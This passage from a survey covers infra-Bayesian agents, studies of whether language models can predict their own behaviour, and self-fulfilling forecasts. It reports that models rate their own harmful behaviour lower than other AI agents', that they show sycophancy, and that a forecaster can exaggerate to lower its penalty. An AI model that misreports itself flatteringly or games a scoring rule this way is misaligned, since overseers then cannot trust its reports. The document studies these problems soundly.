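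Kosoy suggests this may be a reasonable test of whether a decision problem is fair. It would exclude the version with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, which doesn't seem obviously unfair. Kosoy describes the two known ways to include that version as "a little hacky". One gives impossible situations an infinitely small probability, which complicates the mathematics considerably. The other makes the agent sometimes do the opposite of what it intends, so that a wrong guess about its intention always has some chance of being detected. An agent designed to assume the worst may therefore still need to explore.

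### Is maximin too pessimistic?

People don't usually plan as if everything they can't predict will go as badly as possible, and an agent that did might do nothing but guard against disasters. The theory's defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and weighs the hypotheses by their probabilities.

Suppose the agent gives 95 per cent probability to a hypothesis on which one option pays 10 and another pays 6. It gives the other 5 per cent to a hypothesis on which anything might happen, including a meteor that leaves it with 0 whatever it does. The options are then worth 9.5 and 5.7. The meteor lowers both values but doesn't change the choice.

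Disasters that the agent can guard against are a harder test. Suppose building a shelter loses 1 if there is no meteor and gains 50 if there is one. The shelter is worth building if the probability of a meteor is 5 per cent, since 0.05 × 50 is more than 0.95 × 1, but not if it is 1 per cent. If the agent instead puts the meteor and the ordinary game into a single set, it has no probability for the meteor and will build the shelter however unlikely the meteor is. The reply succeeds only if the agent, or its designer, keeps remote dangers out of the sets that contain ordinary possibilities. Deciding where to put them requires some of the judgement about probabilities that Knightian uncertainty was meant to make unnecessary.

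Defenders also point out that the agent can learn. Kosoy says that if the true environment belongs to one of the agent's sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. But not every set allows learning. If an adversary chooses a coin's bias only once, the agent can learn the bias from the tosses and bet accordingly, but past tosses don't help it predict the next one if the adversary can choose a new bias each time.

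The Nirvana trick doesn't depend on pessimism, since an agent that assumed the best and expected an infinite penalty for a wrong guess would also take one box. The reason to assume the worst is that the agent can then expect at least the value it calculated if the hypothesis is true, a guarantee that an optimistic agent lacks.

### A first implementation

Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it mainly on bandits, problems modelled on slot machines in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms. When they gave it a single distribution and no Knightian uncertainty, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as it should.

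In one test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown picks new probabilities before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying more, because arm 1's probability might be kept high only until the agent switches. The infra-Bayesian agent beat Bayesian agents in the worst case, but each of those agents was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed combinations as equally likely would also pull arm 2.

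Their version of Newcomb's problem puts $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking only the second box pays 10α dollars on average and taking both pays 11 − 10α, so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly both above and below that accuracy. But it already knew the payoffs, the accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no use for the Nirvana trick. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same information would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of choosing whole policies, but it is a weak test of worst-case reasoning.

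The most informative test involves a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is risky. The table gives the median regret, meaning the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows everything:

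| Worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent, correct prior | Bayesian agent, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | not tested |

The agent with the wrong prior assigned a risky world a probability of 1 per cent when the true figure was 99 per cent. It suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for each of the other two agents. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding an arm that was usually harmless, so its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues thus show that worst-case planning protects an agent that would otherwise badly underestimate a danger, but doesn't help an agent with accurate probabilities and may make it perform much worse.

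The agent's regret can also keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, so more experience doesn't necessarily close the gap. The implementation handles only problems in which a choice doesn't affect later situations, so it couldn't yet help Professor Procrastinate, whose answer to the editor today determines whether he has a review to write next month.

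## How well language models predict their own behaviour

The agents in these theories have self-models because their designers built them in. Language models show how much an agent can predict about itself without a built-in self-model. Given any text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, so it is a policy whose actions are words. Developers train it to continue text, not to describe this policy. When someone asks what it would do in some situation, its answer is also a continuation of text, and may not match what it does.

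Researchers test a model's predictions about itself by asking it in one conversation what it would do in a situation, and putting it in that situation in another. The second conversation doesn't include the prediction, so the model can't respond to it by doing the opposite, as the box with two lights does.

### Accuracy, advantage and access

A model can correctly predict its own behaviour without self-knowledge. For example, it may correctly predict that it would answer 36 if asked for 9 × 4, but anyone who can multiply would predict the same. A model has an advantage if it predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence does. It has internal access if changing its internal state would change its prediction. An advantage suggests internal access but doesn't prove it, since the outsider may do worse for other reasons.

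*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether a model can judge its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, more accurately than other models can. The model wrote a sentence and then judged its temperature, and other models made the same judgement from the request and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the others. This is what one would expect if any reader can infer a high temperature from a strange sentence.

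### Hypothetical questions

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues tested how accurately models predict their own behaviour by asking them what they would output in response to a given prompt. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did moderately well. Laine and colleagues also gave models situations that two decision rules fitted equally well and asked which rule they would use, and every model scored only slightly above chance.

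In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. They asked about properties of its answer, because a model can reproduce the whole answer just by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and is asked for the second character of its response, it should answer "u". The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

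Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that the training had left out. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They also trained other models on the same facts about the target:

| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | Outsider's accuracy |
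|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one being better at prediction in general. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't help much. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points at predicting itself.

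The trained models also became better at estimating how likely their different answers were, although the training examples gave only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal outputs "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. When predicting the second character of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70 per cent. Training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

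In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Where its answers to new prompts had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

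Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by starting to work out its answer internally and then reporting the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, or the length of a response, because a model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first word. The model is like an agent that can run a short calculation about its own program but not a long one.

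The advantage also disappeared when models predicted whether they would change an answer if a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

### Similarity between models

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue that this kind of advantage can come from similarity. Two models trained on different data may generalise differently from the same examples, so an outsider may mispredict the target even if the target has no special access to itself. A fairer test would use an outsider nearly identical to the target.

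Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models without any extra training. They measured which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. They did the same with pairs of possible next words. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should fit them better than they fit those of a very similar model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers its training started from. They found that the more similar two models were, the better one model's answers fitted the other's probabilities, and that a model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict.

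The lack of a benefit beyond similarity is weaker evidence against models having access to their own preferences than it seems, because perfect reports could produce the same result. Suppose one model reported its preferences perfectly, and those preferences had a correlation of 0.8 with a second model's. The reports would then have a correlation of 1 with the first model's preferences and 0.8 with the second's, just as similarity alone would predict. The poor quality of the reports is stronger evidence against access. In the grammar test, the correlation between models' answers and their preferences was never above 0.25. But these models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did badly before they were trained. Song and colleagues allow that other models or settings might give a positive result.

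Lindsey interprets the dispute as showing that language models do model themselves better than they model others, because each has access to its own learned concepts. He doesn't think these results show that a model is aware of how it processes anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar distinction in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model that simulates its own answer uses internal states that no outsider has, but it need not represent those states as its own. Singh et al. compare this to judging whether a review is positive, which also relies on internal states but which nobody calls introspection.

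Later tests for an advantage gave conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict how their answers would change if the prompt were different. Neither model predicted its own changes better than the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than an outside model's explanation did, even when the outside model was stronger. Some models may have gained from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had an advantage. The outside models came from different model families, though, so this result is open to the objection about similarity.

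### Coming words and unfinished reasoning

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had not been trained to predict their own behaviour. In one task, a model had to name the k-th word of the answer it would give to a prompt, with k between 1 and 10, without writing out any reasoning. The ten models scored between 38 and 60 per cent, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring highest. Some of these questions need little foresight, because a model can name its first word by starting its answer.

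Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Unlike in Binder's study, the other models had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, so their lower scores may only reflect having less information about it.

One task asks a model to predict the result of reasoning it hasn't done. Naphade and colleagues gave the model a hard ethical dilemma with two options, let it reason in writing ten times, and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning, and separately to solve the dilemma immediately. As a hypothetical example, suppose it chooses option A 80 per cent of the time after reasoning but 40 per cent of the time when it answers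 immediately. If it predicts A 70 per cent of the time, it has predicted most of the effect of reasoning.

GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later behaviour. But asking for a prediction may simply make it consider the dilemma more carefully. They found signs of this in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which spread its attention more evenly over the text when predicting than when answering immediately. When they applied the same spread of attention to the immediate answers, it reproduced about 24 per cent of the difference between those answers and the predictions. They suggest that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the predictions are closer to the reasoned choices because the model has considered the dilemma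 more carefully, rather than because it has access to its later behaviour.

They also found a simple way self-prediction could arise without training for it. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. When they later asked the model what its first or second word would be, it tended to give the assigned word, although its training had included no such questions. The model had linked the prompt to the word and reused that link when asked about itself.

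### Tendencies across many situations

An agent can know its next act without knowing how it tends to behave, and language models seem to be in roughly this position. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models on nine evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination, misuse of tools and lying under pressure. They tested three of the models both with and without written reasoning.

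The evaluation of sycophancy, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject. The model then predicted these rates. Its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 if they are unrelated. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, which scores 0.

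Averaged over models and evaluations, the correlations were:

| Information given | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | An outside model, about the model | 0.28 |
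| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to show that the general question is better, but there is no evidence here that the model used private knowledge about itself. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. They conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants, and apply it to themselves.

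In the evaluation of factual knowledge, there was almost nothing individual for a model to know about itself, because the models found the same subjects hard and only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to a model. But in the evaluations of whether a model follows company policy while serving a customer, most of the variation was specific to a model, up to about 97 per cent. These evaluations are also harder to predict because the model saw only the opening of a long interaction. The result is clearest for the single-question evaluations, where the model saw everything that defined the test.

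Models consistently estimated a lower rate of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. They were a little less modest about their abilities. To forecast harmful behaviour, asking a model about AI agents in general therefore works at least as well as asking it about itself, and gives a less flattering answer.

The larger and newer models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, described their own behaviour about as poorly as the smaller models did. The difference was 0.02, but the margin of error was wide enough that a modest improvement can't be ruled out. When written reasoning improved a model's predictions about itself, it improved that model's predictions about other models just as much.

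### Training a model on its own record

An obvious way to improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour is to train it on a record of that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using a measure of how readily each one says yes. All four became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed how readily they said yes, so the record was partly out of date by the end of training. Self-AIXI has a similar problem, because adding its own policy to its hypotheses can change that policy.

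How much this matters depends on how far the behaviour moves. Gemma's measure shifted by only 0.05, and its predictions correlated at about 0.94 or more with both its old and new behaviour. Llama's shifted by 0.27, and Blandfort and Pawar say the trained model partly describes the model as it was before training. One could measure the new behaviour and train again, but each round may move the behaviour further. The process ends only at a fixed point, where training on the record leaves the recorded behaviour unchanged.

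They also repeated Binder's kind of training, with 30,000 questions about single answers. Llama's accuracy on new types of question rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation for its tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 34.2 to 70.2 per cent, while its correlation went from 0.13 to 0.20. Training on rates improved some predictions of rates for the kind of behaviour in the training examples, but not for other kinds.

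Blandfort and Pawar propose an explanation but haven't tested it. When a model is about to answer a prompt, its internal state already contains information about the answer, so training only has to teach the model to report that information. How often the model gives way across a whole subject is a property of its whole policy, and isn't in its internal state at any one moment. The model follows the policy without having a description of it, so training can only teach it the rate as a separate fact, like a date in history.

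Some experiments suggest that models can describe their tendencies without seeing a record of their choices. Lindsey recounts how Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options by giving their features randomly chosen weights. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately. Nobody could guess random weights from a general theory of AI assistants, so this is better evidence that a model has knowledge of itself in particular than its statement that it is helpful. Singh and colleagues note that the model may have stored the weights as facts about itself during training, rather than observing its decisions as it makes them. In either case, the tendency was narrow and recently trained, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies that nobody had deliberately taught.

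### What the model would have decided without a fact

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models what they would have decided if they hadn't known a particular fact. They could check the answers by deleting the fact and asking the model again. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the race and gender of the person concerned.

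They measured each answer by its log odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The table shows the average distance from the answer the same model gave when the text didn't mention race or gender:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
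| Rewrite the case without them, then judge only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A perfect self-predictor would score 0 in the third row, but both models were clearly inaccurate. They were further from their uninformed answers when they tried to estimate them than when they simply answered. For Qwen, the typical error grew from a factor of about 4 in the odds to a factor of about 235. Much of this increase was a general shift towards yes, and the instruction did partly reduce the bias between groups. An error this large doesn't always change the decision, since going from fairly sure to almost certain of yes is also a large change in log odds.

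The fourth row is the most surprising, because the model was given the redacted case and only had to judge that. Having read the original earlier in the conversation still changed its answer. People have the same difficulty, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. A copy that has not seen the fact can give its own decision, so the model does not have to predict it. When asked what they would have decided without knowing the fact, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35 per cent of the time and Qwen 8 per cent. Qwen's questions to the copy often included pronouns that revealed the person's gender. When the researchers supplied answers from copies that had not seen the fact, the models usually adopted them.

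### Words a model has yet to write

If models simulate their answers, they should contain some trace of an answer before they write it. The best-known evidence comes from a study of rhyme in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that the model could have improvised, choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have picked "rabbit" first and built the line towards it.

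*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it. At the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second, its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) already contained a pattern that stood for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this pattern, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, so the pattern had been shaping the whole line. Adding a pattern for "green" could make the line end in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

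Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call something planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also causes earlier words that prepare for it. Their simplest test is "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". The largest of five Qwen-3 models, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the representation of "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. In couplets, though, even the larger models seldom chose the earlier words to suit the rhyme, although they often identified it in advance.

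Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. They changed the activations of 23 openly available models at the end of a first line of verse to steer the second line towards a different rhyme, and the second line usually used that rhyme. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with a line ending "where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

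Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found reason to doubt that these changes always act on a plan. In the largest models of all three families they tested, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break after the first line. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of cases. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B responded only to changes at the last word of the first line, which suggests that they keep drawing on that word to produce the rhyme. Changing its activations may therefore alter the model's instruction about what to rhyme with, rather than a rhyming word it has already chosen.

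Such traces are also rare outside tasks that require them. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's classifiers predicted the word eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequency alone. The traces that do exist are more like intentions than forecasts, because they help to produce the word they represent.

### Can a model report its own internal state?

A model's representation of a coming word helps it predict its own behaviour only if it can use that representation when asked. Tests of this internal access are easy to get wrong. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the words did as well as the model. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than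 it would have by always guessing the more common label.

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the activations directly. He told Claude models that he might inject a thought, then added the pattern for some concept to their activations. About 20 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept before it had written anything that could have revealed it. Singh and colleagues object that the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They had no access to Claude's activations, so they tested four openly available models. They added trials in which a strange prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection, and the models often reported an injection in these trials too.

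Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-prediction, because it concerns whether a model meant to say something. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. But when he went back and added the pattern for "bread" to its activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect.

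This is good evidence of internal access, because the text was the same in every case and only the earlier activations differed. The objection about unusual states is weaker here, since Lindsey also injected unrelated words as a control and counted only the additional effect of the matching word. The mechanism could still be as simple as comparing the reply with what the model's activations made likely at that point, and Lindsey accepts that such abilities may be shallow and specialised. They were also unreliable, and the experiment tested a word the model had apparently already said rather than one it had yet to choose.

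## Learned systems whose predictions of themselves affect what they do

Researchers who test a language model's self-predictions usually hide the prediction from the model when it acts. But in ordinary use, a language model reads everything it has written so far, and developers may train later models on its output. In either case, a prediction can change the behaviour it describes.

### One network for the world and the self

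Suppose a network learns from recorded histories of an agent's actions and observations by predicting each item from the items before it. It estimates P(e | h, a) when the next item is an observation, as a world model does, and P(a | h) when the next item is an action, as a self-model does. In a chat, the user's words are observations and the network's own words are actions, but the network predicts both as text.

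A developer can turn this predictor into an agent by having it take the actions it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues see today's language-model agents as joint predictors of this kind, though developers usually start with the predictor and then adjust its actions to earn more reward. At first, the "self-model" describes the people or programs whose actions were recorded, rather than the agent itself. This causes problems if those people or programs knew something the records leave out.

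### Imitating someone who knows more

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a minimal example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. When the model only watches the expert, it starts by giving each box a probability of ½. After seeing the expert open box 1, it correctly becomes certain that the prize is there.

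Now the model acts alone. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it conditions on this choice as though the expert had made it, it concludes:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

It would be just as certain if it had picked box 2. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves out the probability that the expert would have made this choice, so the answer correctly stays at ½.

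The error can even outweigh evidence against it. In a second example, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that arm 3 is the best was 0.2, and it becomes:

Conditioning: (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

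Intervening: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.08

When the conditioning model pulls an arm and loses, it assigns that arm a higher probability of being the best, although a loss should lower it. Pulling the arm multiplies its odds against any other arm by six, and losing divides them by only three, so the odds double. In one of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the conditioning model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and never tried the best one. In all three runs with intervening, the model pulled the best arm at least four times in the last five.

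To know when to treat its choice as an intervention, the model needs to know what causes what. If someone filled the boxes after seeing its choice, for example, the choice would be real evidence about the contents. Ortega and colleagues propose a form of training that teaches the model to treat its own actions correctly. The model acts, the expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and training makes the expert's action more probable. The expert must be available throughout training. They left open how to do the same from recordings alone, which don't show what would have followed a different action.

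### When one's own action is good evidence

Conditioning does no harm if the records include everything the expert knew, or if the observations soon reveal it. It is also correct if the link between actions and hidden facts holds for the model itself, as it does for an agent playing against its twin but not for the imitator, whose random pick is unrelated to the prize.

This suggests another repair, which is to train the model on records of its own play. If the records show it opening the wrong box half the time, conditioning gives the right answer of ½. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They first trained it on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every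 game, but the other five varied, so the model had to guess them. It still predicted that the lock would open once it had set them, as it always had for the experts. After the model was trained on its own games, a measure of the gap between the predicted and true chances of opening fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the lock about as often as before, 17 per cent of the time, up from 16.

Ortega and colleagues had warned that a language model retrained on its own text would only confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible, because the padlock records showed whether each attempt had failed, whereas false sentences on web pages aren't labelled as false. In the 2025 study *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, a model learned addition from its own answers without such labels, and its accuracy on the problems it had got wrong fell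 further with each round. It could still generalise to new problems as long as there weren't too many errors.

### A model that expects to play badly

Records can also mislead a model about its own later moves. In a game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, and starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses.

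Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win only a quarter of the time, because they need two more. A developer then asks the model to play as winners play. Among winners, the share who started with a diamond is ¼ / (¼ + ½) = ⅓, so the model starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It usually passes over this opening because the players it learned from usually failed to follow a first diamond with two more. Yet a diamond is the best opening for the model, which would then choose two more and win.

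Retraining the model on the games it wins corrects this. The model now wins every game that it starts with a diamond, so the share rises to ½, then ⅔, then ⅘. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to an optimal policy in finite games if every action starts with a nonzero probability.

The experiment used noughts and crosses against a random opponent. Two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. But the mismatch between how the model played when asked to win and how it predicted play in general rose from 4.48 to 4.63. The theorem guarantees that this mismatch will disappear only in the limit, so the experiment shows that the model played better, but not that its predictions of itself improved.

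Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, built a fuller version of this loop for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One network predicts actions, observations and rewards. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, including its own later moves, and then acts with probability:

π(a | h) ∝ P(a | h) × exp(β × Q(h, a))

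Here ∝ means "in proportion to", Q is the simulated reward and β sets how much that reward counts. The agent therefore starts from its prediction of itself and shifts it towards actions with higher simulated reward. Weis and colleagues then retrain the network on the resulting games, so it learns to predict the improved agent, much as Self-AIXI does.

The agents learned to cooperate when half of their games were against other learners and half against simple fixed strategies. If they trained only with another learner, or if someone told them what kind of opponent they faced, they ended up defecting. Agents without any predictive model also learned to cooperate in the same mix of games, so the cooperation isn't evidence that the agents treated each other as twins. Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to each player pressing an adaptable opponent to give way.

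### When the environment reacts to the policy

A self-driving car's reward depends on its policy as well as on what it does today, because people who share the road with it soon learn how it behaves. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, point out that a car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days may learn that careful driving earns more reward. But once other drivers know that it is always careful, they cut in front of it.

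They study learners that estimate the value of each action and come to take the one with the highest estimate, as Q-learning and SARSA do. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability p of taking one box, but not how the learner's random choice will turn out:

Taking one box: 10p

Taking both: 10p + 5

Average for the whole policy: 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at any given p, taking both earns 5 more. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates are accurate, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that its actions look best given that the learner follows it. A learner that never stops exploring can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5. One that stops exploring may settle on taking one box because it doesn't discover the extra 5, so leaving an action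 untested can help here, unlike in the 5-and-10 problem.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Damascus problem with a free journey, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the action that looks better can't give both actions equal probability, so its preferred action keeps changing. A softmax learner, which gives actions of similar value similar probabilities, can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which being caught in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The learner reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough.

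Even that fails in what they call the Repellor Problem, where the only ratifiable policy gives each of three actions a probability of one third. Close to that policy, what the learner learns pushes it away, and they prove that a broad group of softmax learners never settles. They suspect the same of a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and losing subtracts ten times as much reward as winning adds. In five simulated runs, the learner kept moving from one favourite action to another, and stayed longer with each new one.

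The problems were small, and the learners stored their estimates in a table. The theorem about what a learner can settle on also applies to neural networks, provided their estimates become accurate.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that a customer may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They distinguish a stable model, which would not change if retrained on the outcomes it brings about, from an optimal one, which has the smallest error after accounting for its influence on the outcomes.

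To see how the two differ, suppose a model must state the probability p that it will finish a task. A confident forecast makes it persist, so suppose its actual chance of finishing is 0.3 + 0.5p. Its penalty is the squared difference between p and the result, which is 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Actual chance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
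| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which is a fixed point because announcing it makes it true. But a forecast of 1 gets the lowest penalty, even though the model would then have only an 80 per cent chance of finishing. Exaggerating lowers the penalty because it makes the result easier to predict.

The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule: honest forecasts get the best average score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes they don't, and McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is a case with exactly one fixed point in which some other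 forecast scores better. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a suitable rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the penalty for the same mistake is then vastly larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Repeated retraining avoids the exaggeration because each round treats the latest results as fixed. A model that first forecasts 0.2 finishes 40 per cent of the time, so it next forecasts 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, and approaches 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the model's influence on the results is weak enough and its measure of error is well behaved. If the model instead finishes with probability 1 − p when it forecasts p, the forecasts alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever.

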